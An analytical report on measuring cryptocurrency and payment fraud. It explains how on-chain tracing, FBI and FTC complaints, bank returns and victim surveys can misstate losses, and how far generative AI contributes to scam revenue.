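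**Cross-chain transfers** can cause analysts to count the same money twice. Suppose victims pay a gang 100,000 USDT on Tron, and the gang moves the money to Ethereum through a bridge, a service that takes tokens on one blockchain and pays out on another. An analyst who knows the gang's addresses on both chains and adds up the deposits gets about 200,000. The usual filter for double counting fails because the sender on Ethereum is the bridge, not the gang. Matching amounts and times across the two chains, allowing for the fee, usually reveals the duplicate. This error may be becoming more common. TRM Labs found that ransomware groups' bridge activity grew by 66% over 2024 and 2025, while their mixer activity fell by 37%. An analyst will also undercount revenue if victims pay on a chain the analysis doesn't cover. TRM's total includes transfers on only five blockchains.

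Counting laundering networks' wallets as scam wallets can greatly inflate estimates of scam revenue, because brokers pool money from many customers. According to Burns Koven, Chainalysis traced a ransom paid by a trafficked worker in the KK Park compound in Myanmar to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds. The ransom was criminal income but not fraud revenue. The Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group received more than $39.6 billion in 2025 by TRM Labs' count, which is more than TRM's figure for all cryptocurrency fraud worldwide that year. An analyst who labelled Huione's wallets as a scam would therefore more than double the global total, so TRM leaves laundering out of its revenue figures. Brokers' wallets tend to receive large sums from many unrelated sources, including other kinds of crime, whereas a scam's receiving address mostly collects smaller payments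 from exchanges.

Faster laundering can also make fraud appear to be collapsing if researchers measure wallet balances instead of deposits. TRM Labs reports that many fraud networks now move money on within 48 hours, and that the average balance in scam wallets fell sharply across 2024 and 2025.

### How measured revenue can fall while fraud grows

Once an analyst has removed false deposits, measured revenue is true revenue multiplied by coverage, the share of that revenue received at addresses the analyst has identified. Suppose a group of gangs takes $100 million in a year and coverage is 60%. The gangs then adopt AI tools, and their revenue rises 30% to $130 million. Over the same period they also start replacing their addresses more often, so coverage falls to 40%.

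- Measured revenue in the first year: 100 × 0.6 = $60 million
- Measured revenue in the second year: 130 × 0.4 = $52 million

The analyst records a fall of 13%. If only AI had changed the gangs' revenue, the true multiplier would be 1.3 but the measured one would be 0.87, so AI would appear to have reduced their revenue. Any coverage below about 46% in the second year would turn the true increase into a measured decline. If better detective work instead raised coverage from 40% to 60% while true revenue stayed the same, measured revenue would grow by half.

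AI could plausibly cause some of the address churn. Addresses are free, but a gang that gives each victim a different one has to keep track of who was told to pay where. Software that already runs the conversations can easily do this tracking, which is tedious for coerced workers. If AI does add to the churn, coverage would fall fastest among the gangs that gained most from AI, and the records would leave out the revenue the analyst wants to measure.

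Unequal coverage also distorts comparisons within a single year. If two gangs each take $10 million, but the analyst knows 80% of one gang's addresses and 40% of the other's, the first will appear to earn twice as much. This is one reason to be careful with Chainalysis's finding that scams with traceable payments to AI vendors earn 4.5 times as much as others, since investigators may know more about operations that leave more traces.

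An analyst can estimate coverage by setting aside some complaints instead of using them as seeds. If 200 of these complaints describe payments totalling $5 million, and $3 million of that went to addresses already on the analyst's list, coverage is about 60%. The analyst should repeat the check for each year, because changes in coverage affect the measured trend.

The check works only if the complaints resemble the payments that nobody reported. For DeadBolt, it gave a figure far above the true one. Dutch police had tricked the gang into releasing keys for 155 payment addresses, and the scanning services' data contained 30 of them, which suggests coverage of 19%. The true figure was 2.6% of addresses. Both lists most likely leaned towards victims whose devices were still locked, while most people who had paid had already recovered their files and no longer showed up. Complaints about scams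 probably have a similar bias, because investigators can get help from victims who kept the scammer's address but not from those who never report. The check can still show whether coverage is rising or falling if the bias stays about the same from year to year.

### Totals that grow after publication

Tracing companies often discover a scam address long after victims paid into it. They then add its past deposits to the year in which the money arrived, so old totals keep growing. Chainalysis first put cryptocurrency scam revenue for 2024 at $9.9 billion and later raised that to $12 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. For 2025, Chainalysis has identified at least $14 billion and expects the total to exceed $17 billion.

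Chainalysis's $17 billion forecast for 2025 is based on past revisions to its estimates. Its annual estimates have risen by an average of 24% after first publication, according to Binance's *Crypto Crime Reaches New Record in 2025, Losses Could Exceed US$17 Billion*, and adding 24% to $14 billion gives about $17.4 billion. The company's projection of $12.4 billion for 2024 came close. The 2025 forecast was still unconfirmed in June 2026, when Chainalysis again gave $14 billion as the minimum and $17 billion as the possible total, according to AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*.

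The growth rate from 2024 to 2025 depends on which estimates are compared. The first estimate for 2025, $14 billion, is 17% higher than the revised estimate for 2024, $12 billion. PYMNTS used the 17% figure in its headline and attributed the rise to AI scams. Comparing the first estimates for both years, $14 billion and $9.9 billion, gives 41%. Comparing the projected $17 billion for 2025 with the revised $12 billion for 2024 gives 42%. Comparing estimates of the same age is fairer, unless the company has become quicker at finding addresses. In that case, the first estimate for 2025 is more complete than the first estimate for 2024 was, and 41% is too high.

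The revisions are also large compared with the effect being measured. AI contributed 10% of all fraud revenue in the previous section's hypothetical country, and Chainalysis's average revision is more than twice that percentage.

Totals for all cryptocurrency crime are revised even more. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis raised its figure for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. Its first figure for 2024 was $40.9 billion, which had risen to $57.2 billion by the time Torpey wrote *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. The broad total also can't substitute for a fraud figure, because Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) attributes most of the jump to $154 billion in 2025 to entities under sanctions.

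TRM Labs reports far more scam revenue than Chainalysis. Its annual report gives $35 billion for 2025, made up of $23 billion in verified fraud and $12 billion from complaints, many of them to a reporting website that it runs. The verified part alone is 64% above Chainalysis's minimum. TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, an explainer updated in April 2026, puts the total at about $30 billion and doesn't explain the difference.

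The two companies also disagree about the direction of change. Chainalysis estimates that scam revenue rose in 2025, while TRM Labs estimates that it fell from $38 billion to $35 billion. TRM reasonably warns against reading this as a real decline, because reports arrive late and the 2025 figure will probably grow. Two leading tracing companies using the same public ledgers therefore cannot yet settle whether cryptocurrency fraud grew in a year when both say scammers greatly increased their use of AI.

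### Labels that outsiders cannot check

Anyone can confirm that an address received 240,000 USDT, but only the tracing company that labelled the address a scam knows why it did so. The company sells access to its labels, so it has little reason to publish them. Academic studies are generally more open. Of the twelve that Gomez and colleagues surveyed, eight released the seed addresses they traced from, but only two stated the exact point in the blockchain where they stopped counting.

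Public seeds cannot replace the private lists. Using the addresses available to them in 2023, Gomez and colleagues could trace about $5 million in bitcoin paid to 31 Ponzi schemes. TRM Labs attributes $6.1 billion to pyramid and Ponzi schemes in 2025 alone. The periods and blockchains differ, but most of the gap must come from addresses that only TRM Labs has identified, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those it has labelled correctly.

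Definitions add to the uncertainty. Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025 through nearly 1,800 wallets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). TRM Labs' figure for Chinese-language escrow and laundering networks is over $100 billion. A Senate Banking Committee advisory quotes both figures and introduces the second with "similarly", although it is more than six times the first. TRM may be counting everything that passes through the escrow services, while Chainalysis may be counting a narrower set of launderers. Without both lists of addresses, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference comes from definitions and how much from detection.

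The standard of evidence can also vary within a single total. Thomson Reuters says forensic firms count "what they can prove on-chain". That description fits TRM's $23 billion in verified fraud better than the $12 billion from complaints, some of which may name the wrong address or report the same operation under several names.

Outsiders have some indirect ways to test the address labels. Burns Koven presented data showing that, since about 2022, daily payments to addresses labelled as romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. Random mislabelling would not produce this pattern, so the labels evidently capture some real activity run from East and Southeast Asia. The labelled addresses could still include wallets belonging to money-laundering brokers, since those in the region presumably take the same week off.

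The companies could allow a better test without giving away their product. They could let an independent auditor examine the evidence for a random sample of labelled addresses. They could also publish how much of each year's total they had identified after six months, one year and two years. Analysts could then compare 2024 and 2025 as each looked one year on, and see whether the companies were finding addresses faster or slower than before.

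## Reading loss reports and payment-fraud statistics

Much fraud leaves no record on a blockchain, so analysts also rely on victims' complaints, payments that bank employees record as fraudulent, and survey answers. The totals from any of these sources can rise or fall because people report differently, even if fraudsters take as much as before.

### Complaints, bank returns and surveys

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of those losses. Complainants outside the United States accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the total. The complaint form has no box for the type of scam, and Bagdoyan (2026), of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Consumer Protection* that FBI analysts work out the crime type and the actual loss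 from each complainant's own account. Each complaint gets only one type, so a romance scam that ends in a fake investment is counted as either romance fraud or investment fraud.

The second large series comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) reports 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of the losses came from investment scams. The FTC gathers reports from consumers and from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two totals to get $36.8 billion would count many of the same losses twice.

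UK Finance (2026), by contrast, collects losses and case numbers from its member banks. It counts a case for each card or account, so one person can count as several cases. The trade publication Payment Expert (2026) reported that in 2025 authorised losses rose 19% to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million. A bank can often spot a stolen card itself, but it usually learns of an authorised fraud only when the customer calls, because the payment looked ordinary. It may also miss a loss like Ruth's, because her money went from the bank to her own account at an exchange.

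The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) compile returns from payment companies across the European Economic Area. Their latest figures are for 2024. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent payments at €4.2 billion, up 17%, including €2.5 billion in credit transfers, up 24%. The ECB and EBA's *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025) puts losses on credit transfers at €2.2 billion, up 16%. The €2.5 billion is the value of the fraudulent transfers, while the €2.2 billion is the amount ultimately lost, presumably after banks recovered part of the money. Either measure can show a trend, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout.

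A victim survey asks a sample of the public whether they have lost money, so it reaches people who told nobody. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) asked British victims about their experience of fraud and of reporting it. Surveys of the public generally miss companies' losses. All three kinds of series miss victims who don't yet know they have been defrauded. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not realised that anything was wrong.

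### Totals that fell while AI spread

Singapore has the clearest decline. Scam losses there fell 17.9% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, and the number of cases fell 27.6%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that losses fell another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and cases of S$100,000 or more fell 24.5%.

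Reported losses in Australia rose 7.8% in 2025 to A$2.18 billion but remained 29.7% below their peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* by the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. The ACCC combines data from five bodies. In the first quarter of 2026, losses reported to one of them, Scamwatch, fell 17% to A$76.7 million, and losses reported to police fell to A$187.7 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026).

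These declines are good evidence against the idea that AI must push losses up everywhere, but AI may still have added to the losses that remained. Suppose fraudsters take 100 one year, and new defences would have cut that to 70 the next year if nobody had used AI. If they take 82 instead, AI has added 12 even though the total fell by 18%.

The Singapore police attribute the fall in losses to measures such as directives requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams. They may well be right, though they are assessing their own work. Gangs may also have turned to countries that are easier to target, in which case Singapore's losses fell without much change in the world total.

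Singapore's median loss rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The rise is equally consistent with AI making each scam more persuasive and with defences stopping low-value mass scams first and leaving the bigger ones. The police figures can't separate these two explanations.

The size of a fall in losses also depends on which edition of the figures an analyst uses. The Singapore police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to MustShareNews' *Scam cases in S'pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025* (2025). A year later they revised that figure to S$500.2 million and put losses for the first half of 2026 at S$410.6 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The official fall of 17.9% is measured from the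 revised 2025 figure, while comparing the first estimates for each year gives a fall of 10%. The number of cases for early 2025 hardly changed between editions, so the police had evidently learned of larger losses in cases they already knew about.

British figures have the same problem in the other direction. UK Finance first put authorised losses for 2024 at a little over £450 million, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). The 19% growth it now reports for 2025 implies a 2024 figure of about £484 million. Comparing the 2025 total with the original 2024 figure would give growth of about 28%.

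Comparing figures from different editions of the European payment-fraud report can make a rise look like a fall. In 2024 the ECB and EBA put fraud in 2022 at €4.3 billion, according to Risk Compliance's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud* (2024). They have since lowered that figure to €3.4 billion, according to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*. The €4.2 billion for 2024 is slightly below the old figure but about 24% above the new one. When late information causes the revisions, as it seems to in Singapore, an analyst should compare estimates made equally long after the periods they cover. A downward revision as large as Europe's suggests corrected data or a changed method, in which case only figures from the same edition are comparable.

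### More reports without more fraud

Few fraud victims complain to the authorities. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 US Department of Justice estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. When reporting rates are this low, a small change in them has a large effect on reported losses. If victims reported 5% of their losses one year and 6.3% the next, reported losses would rise by 26% with no change in fraud, which would account for the FBI's entire increase for 2025. There is no evidence that reporting rose by this much, but a publicity campaign or better advice from bank staff could plausibly raise the reporting rate by a percentage point.

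Estimating total losses from reported losses requires a further assumption about who doesn't report. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, and the FTC's estimates of their actual losses range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

A hypothetical example shows how such a wide range can arise. Suppose victims report $100 million in small losses and $900 million in large ones. If these reports cover 5% of the money lost in each group, the true total is $20 billion. If they cover 5% of the small losses but half of the large ones, the total is $2 billion plus $1.8 billion, or $3.8 billion. People are probably more likely to report large losses than small ones, so applying a single reporting rate to all losses tends to overstate the total.

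The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that losses rose 25.8% in 2025. Its total and its cryptocurrency figure are both about 7.1 times the FBI's, so its growth rate repeats the FBI's and is not independent evidence.

The mix of reports can change too. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose 25%. Scams may have succeeded more often, perhaps with the help of AI, or people who saw through a scam and lost nothing may have stopped reporting it.

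Reimbursement gives victims a direct reason to report fraud. Suppose British victims lose £600 million to authorised fraud in each of two years. They report 75% of it to their banks in the first year and 90% in the second, when the banks have to pay most of them back. Recorded losses rise 20%, from £450 million to £540 million, although fraudsters took no more money. Britain's actual recorded losses rose 19% in 2025, the first full year under its reimbursement rules.

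The rules could also lower the figures, because a bank that must pay for fraud has a reason to classify a doubtful case as a dispute between buyer and seller. Researchers can test for these effects by comparing payments that the rules cover with payments they don't, such as transfers abroad. If AI is causing the rise, losses should grow in both groups, whereas a change in reporting should appear mainly among the covered payments. The test is imperfect because gangs can change how they ask to be paid.

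Reimbursement rates depend on which losses are counted. Banks returned £354.3 million to victims in 2025, or 61% of all authorised losses, but they reimbursed 89% of the losses covered by the reimbursement rules in the rules' first 15 months, as the consultancy Neopay notes. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) explains that the data behind the 89% rate include amounts below the £100 excess and above the £85,000 cap, and it calls comparisons with 2024 only indicative. Reimbursements should not be subtracted from an estimate of criminals' revenue, because the bank bears the cost.

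### Large losses, moved categories and double counts

A small number of victims account for much of the money lost. The FTC attributes the growth in reported losses since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. In the FBI's data, 18,589 complainants lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency, about a tenth of all complaints involving cryptocurrency. The FBI's average loss of $20,699 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical victim lost, and a few hundred very large cases can shift a national total even when the typical scam has not changed.

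Mistakes in large cases matter for the same reason. The FBI's report lists Oregon's losses to all internet crime in 2025 as $193.2 million, but its losses in cryptocurrency cases alone as $545.9 million, so at least one figure must be wrong. The cryptocurrency figure works out to about $251,000 per complaint, four times the national average, so analysts may have corrected one or two huge claims in the table of total losses but not in the cryptocurrency table. If the error carried through to the national cryptocurrency total, it inflated that total by at least 3%.

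Changes in how complaints are classified can look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while losses from them grew from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, raising the average loss from $63 to $1,127. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Fraudsters are unlikely to have changed their victims that abruptly. The FBI more likely began to sort phishing complaints, or record ages, differently, so the higher average loss may not mean that AI made phishing far more profitable.

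Analysts can reduce this problem by adding related categories together, so that a complaint that moves between them stays in the total. A new label, such as the FBI's for complaints that mention AI, has no figures for earlier years, so it cannot yet show a trend.

One loss can also enter the same series twice. Suppose Ruth reports her $18,000 loss to the FBI in March. In May she pays $2,000 to a scam firm that promises to recover the money. In June she files a second complaint for her total loss of $20,000, so the two complaints add up to $38,000. The FBI removes duplicates where it can, but it warns that the $1.4 billion it recorded for such recovery scams in 2025 may include losses from the original scams.

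### Attempts that banks stop

Loss figures cover only successful frauds. If AI lets criminals make more attempts and banks stop more of them, losses can stay flat even if both sides double their effort.

Suppose fraudsters attempt to take £200 million and banks stop half, so losses are £100 million. The next year, AI raises attempts to £300 million, but better detection stops 70%, so losses fall to £90 million. If the banks would have improved their detection anyway, losses without AI would have been £60 million (30% of £200 million), so AI added £30 million. If the banks improved only because of AI, losses without it would have stayed at £100 million, so AI reduced them by £10 million.

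Some banks publish how much fraud they prevented. According to Payment Expert, British banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That proportion is correct only if it counts just the £703.4 million lost to unauthorised fraud. Including authorised losses would lower it to about 57p. The 70p figure is therefore of little use for measuring the persuasion scams in which AI matters most. Prevented fraud is also harder to count than completed fraud, because a criminal who tries a stolen card ten times may generate ten prevented payments.

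A strong defence can quickly change fraud statistics. European law requires two separate proofs of identity for many card payments. According to the EBA, card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not apply. Criminals have responded by persuading customers to approve the payments themselves. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that such manipulation accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, a sharply higher share than in 2023. AI may have helped with the persuasion, but better card security would have pushed criminals towards it anyway.

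Part of the rise in losses may also reflect growth in payments, since European fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024. But this figure is rounded so coarsely that the actual rate could have risen by half without changing it.

### How one answer can dominate a survey

A survey can capture losses that victims never reported, but its national estimate can rest on one or two unchecked answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains that this happens because very few people suffer large losses, and those few account for most of the money. In its example, one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, and scaling that up to a population of 200 million adds $10 billion to the national total.

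Suppose a survey questions 2,000 adults in a country of 50 million adults, so each respondent represents 25,000 adults. Forty respondents say they lost money to fraud.

| Respondents | Loss each | Contribution to the national total |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | $300 | $285 million |
| 1 | $20,000 | $500 million |
| 1 | $100,000 | $2,500 million |
| **All 40** | | **$3,285 million** |

One person supplies 76% of the total. If that person typed an extra zero and really lost $10,000, the estimate falls to $1,035 million.

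Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero and there are far more non-victims than victims to make mistakes. If 1% of the victims forget a loss, the survey misses less than half a victim on average. But if 1% of the 1,960 non-victims wrongly recall a loss of $500, they add about $250 million to the estimated total, nearly as much as the 38 ordinary victims combined.

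Deleting the largest answers does not solve the problem, because some enormous losses are real. Suppose that one adult in 5,000 loses $100,000, for a true total of $1 billion. About two times in three, a survey of 2,000 people will include none of them, and its estimate of large losses will be zero. If it includes one, the estimate will be $2.5 billion. The average over many surveys would be right, but any single survey is badly wrong, and the difference between two years' surveys is mostly chance.

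Surveys measure the number of victims much better than the amount of money lost. In this example, 2% of respondents were victims, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a 10% change in the number of victims, but enough to show whether fraud affects 2% of adults or 10%. A survey that includes enough victims can also estimate how many of them told a bank or the police, which an analyst needs to know to interpret the other two kinds of series.

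### Reconciling complaints with the blockchain

The FBI recorded $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency in 2025. For the same year, Chainalysis has traced at least $14 billion in scam revenue, and TRM Labs reports $35 billion. These figures differ partly because they cover different victims, crimes and payments. The FBI applies its cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency, so a complaint from someone who wired dollars to a fake cryptocurrency platform may get the label even though no tokens moved.

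An analyst can bring the figures closer together by narrowing the complaints one step at a time.

| Step | Amount remaining ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| All complaints that mention cryptocurrency | 11.4 |
| Keep investment, tech-support, romance, job and government-impersonation scams | 9.5 |
| Remove complainants abroad, assuming the same 8% share as in the FBI's overall losses | 8.7 |
| Keep losses that victims paid in cryptocurrency, with an invented share of 85% | 7.4 |

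The tracing companies' worldwide totals also need to be limited to American victims before they can be compared with the complaint total. The blockchain does not record where victims live, but exchanges know their customers' countries and could publish each country's share. If half of Chainalysis's $14 billion came from Americans, the on-chain figure would be $7 billion, close to the $7.4 billion from complaints.

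That agreement would be partly accidental. The complaints leave out victims who never reported, and the on-chain figure leaves out addresses that Chainalysis has not found. Some payments appear in both figures and some in neither. To learn how much they overlap, an analyst needs to match individual complaints to individual transactions, using the addresses that victims kept. The ledger and the FBI will also put Ruth's loss in different years if she pays in December and complains in February.

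The comparison does help test claims about under-reporting. If Americans reported only 15% of their cryptocurrency losses by value, the reported $7.4 billion would imply actual losses of about $49 billion, well above TRM Labs' total for the whole world. The Consumer Federation of America's figure for cryptocurrency is even higher, at $80.7 billion. Either people who lose large sums in cryptocurrency report far more often than victims in general, or the tracing companies miss most of the fraud. Both are probably true to some extent, but the first is a good reason not to apply a general reporting rate to cryptocurrency fraud.

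### Choosing a series

| Question | Series to start from | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How much do British bank customers lose to authorised fraud? | UK Finance's returns | Reimbursement rules may have changed how many victims report |
| Are Americans losing more to a particular type of scam? | FBI complaints, with related categories combined | A few large cases or a new way of sorting can move the total |
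| What share of victims tell anyone? | A victim survey | Use it for the number of people, not the amount of money |
| Are criminals making more attempts? | Banks' figures for prevented and completed fraud together | Repeated tries inflate the count, and coverage of authorised fraud is poor |
| Did losses fall in countries that tightened their defences? | Police or regulators' series for Singapore and Australia | Compare estimates of the same age, and check whether fraud moved elsewhere |
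| How much did scammers receive in cryptocurrency? | On-chain deposits, checked against complaints | Match country, type of fraud and payment method first |
| How much of the money did AI add? | None of these alone | All of them measure actual revenue or losses, not what fraudsters would have taken without AI |

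## Deciding which frauds used generative AI

To apply the uplift formula, an analyst needs p, the share of fraud revenue that AI-using operations earn. Analysts look for signs of AI use because neither a blockchain nor a bank's returns contain that number. A victim may mention AI in a complaint, a fraudster may pay a seller of AI tools, an AI company may ban an account, or criminals may discuss the tools on a forum. These signs identify very different sets of frauds, and published figures for the AI share range from about 4% of losses to 60%.

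### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first reported AI-related complaints as a separate category in its figures for 2025. It counted 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

A complaint to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, is labelled as AI-related if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. According to IC3, the label is only for tracking and is available only after someone has selected a crime type. Every labelled complaint should therefore appear in the breakdown by crime type, but that breakdown adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, and it is unclear why the rest are missing.

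| Crime type | All losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints that mention AI ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Employment | 363 | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| Romance | 929 | 19.0 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30.3 | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 2,135 | 19.5 | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7.1 | 0.9% |
| **All complaints** | **20,877** | **893** | **4.3%** |

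The high share in investment fraud is more likely due to the many fake platforms that promise profits from AI trading software than to criminals' own use of AI. Voice cloning ought to help most with impersonation, yet impersonation has the lowest share. If Ruth writes that a platform offered her an "AI trading robot", her complaint qualifies for the label even if a person typed every message she received. The label would miss a complaint that doesn't mention AI because the victim never suspected that a chatbot typed the messages.

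The share is even higher, at 38%, for losses to copyright infringement and counterfeiting. Some of those 63 complaints may be about AI products rather than fraud. The FBI could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of the 4,356 investment complaints and separating those in which criminals apparently used AI from those in which they only advertised it.

The average loss is about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI, against $118,500 in all investment complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative, because people who lose more probably write longer accounts, which are more likely to mention AI.

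### What victims miss and what they wrongly suspect

Victims tend to notice AI when it works badly. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the speaker's lips don't match the voice, or a cough has no matching movement on screen. Someone reading text messages has no such clues. As the tools improve, victims will notice AI in a smaller share of the frauds that use it, so the category could shrink while AI use grows.

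Companies may also leave AI out of their complaints. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that official statistics count voice-clone fraud as business email compromise. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $30 million. One more case as large as the fake video meeting in Hong Kong, which cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, would have nearly doubled those losses. But Raza overstates the FBI's documented losses to synthetic-media fraud by putting them in the billions, since losses in the whole AI category came to $893 million.

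Victims can also see AI where there was none. They may mistake a video call over a poor connection for a deepfake, or assume that AI wrote a fluent email when a person did. Some may find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by a machine. News coverage of deepfakes probably leads more victims to mention AI, whether or not criminals are using it more.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 reported frauds involve AI. Victims notice and mention it in 10% of those cases, and 4% of the other 700 victims mention AI wrongly. That gives 30 correct mentions and 28 wrong ones, so 5.8% of complaints mention AI and almost half of those mentions are mistaken. If AI use doubles to 600 of the 1,000 frauds, correct mentions rise to 60 and wrong ones fall to 16, so 7.6% of complaints mention AI. Doubling the number of frauds that use AI therefore raises the number of complaints that mention it by less than a third.

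The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the comparison, because the same gap would appear if most of the scams had used no AI.

### How the same frauds can give 4%, 60% and 456%

In May 2025 Chainalysis reported that 60% of the money victims sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who use AI, up from a little over 20% in 2024. Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* presents this as a rise of almost 200% in the number of successful AI scams. But the percentages measure a share of the money, which a few large gangs could have raised without any increase in the number of scams.

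TRM Labs' best-known figure, from *AI-enabled Fraud*, is that reports of scams using generative AI rose 456% in the year to April 2025. The reports were made on Chainabuse, the public reporting site that TRM runs. Even after this rise, the share of reports that involve AI could be very small. If it had been one in 200 the year before, and the total number of reports had stayed the same, it would now be about one in 36.

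| Published figure | What it measures | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 4% | Share of reported losses to all internet crime, 2025 | The complaint refers to AI |
| Chainalysis, 60% | Share of money sent to known scam wallets, reported in May 2025 | The wallet belongs to a scammer who uses AI |
| TRM Labs, 456% | Growth in the number of reports, year to April 2025 | The report concerns a scam using generative AI |

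The FBI's figure covers every kind of internet crime, while Chainalysis's covers only cryptocurrency scams. Restricting the FBI's data to complaints that mention cryptocurrency makes their coverage more similar, but narrows the gap between the two figures only slightly. AI-related complaints account for $659 million of the $11.4 billion in losses in those complaints, or 5.8%.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counts as AI. Chainalysis classifies money by who received it, so if a gang takes $40 million in a year and uses a face-swapping tool in a few video calls, the whole $40 million counts as AI fraud. The FBI classifies money by whether the victim's complaint mentions AI. If both figures were correct for the same set of frauds, and no victim mentioned AI wrongly, complaints would mention AI for about a tenth of the money that AI-using scammers took (5.8 divided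 by 60). A share that low is plausible because these tools are meant to go unnoticed.

Even so, the 60% is hard to rely on. Chainalysis's definition, as Jakobson gives it, covers using AI for deepfakes, phishing bots, voice cloning, impersonation and fake trading platforms. Nearly every romance-baiting gang has a fake trading platform, and an outsider can't easily tell whether AI helped build it. The definition also lists only tactics, not the evidence Chainalysis requires to decide that a wallet's owner used them. Without knowing that standard, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 20% to 60% came from scammers adopting AI and how much from Chainalysis identifying more of those who already had.

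If the 60% is right, it is an estimate of p, but the multiplier m is still unknown. AI would add about 5% of scam revenue if m were 1.1, and 30% if m were 2.

### Markets for face-swapping software

Many sellers of AI tools advertise in groups on the messaging app Telegram and take payment in cryptocurrency. The best-known market of this kind belonged to the Cambodian conglomerate Huione. Vendors there sold face-swapping software and other AI tools alongside stolen data and laundering services. The OECD's *AI-Driven Crypto Scams Exploit Pig Butchering and Professional Networks* (2025) reports that the market's vendors of scam technology received $375.9 million. "Scam technology" is a broad category, so only part of that money can have been for AI. DL News reports that the revenue of Huione's AI sellers had grown by 1,900% since 2021, though possibly from a very small base.

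Suppose a gang sends 200 USDT to a vendor of face-swapping software. An investigator who has learned the vendor's address, perhaps from an advertisement, can list everyone who paid it. If one of those payers also controls an address that receives victims' money, the investigator can mark the whole operation as AI-linked. DL News reports that Chainalysis has traced such connections between buyers of scam software and romance-baiting scams.

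The method can wrongly label an operation as AI-enabled fraud. Some vendors sell several products, and the ledger shows the amount paid but not which product was bought. Asia Times describes Lighthouse, a seller of phishing kits that received more than 7,000 deposits worth over $1.5 million in three years. Its kits cost $50, and updates cost $20. An analyst could count those payments precisely, but they are evidence of phishing, not of AI. Also, not every buyer of AI tools defrauds the public. According to DL News, North Korean IT workers use software of the kind sold on Huione to disguise themselves in job interviews with Western companies.

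The label also needs a start date. If the gang bought its software in June, labeling the whole year's revenue as AI-assisted would include five months of revenue that the software could not have affected.

The larger problem is that the method misses some frauds that used generative AI. Neither a free model nor a chatbot subscription paid for by card leaves a trace on a blockchain. If the market holds the buyer's money until the vendor delivers, the blockchain may show only a payment into the market's pooled wallet. A gang can also pay the vendor directly from an exchange, and the vendor's records then point to the exchange rather than the gang.

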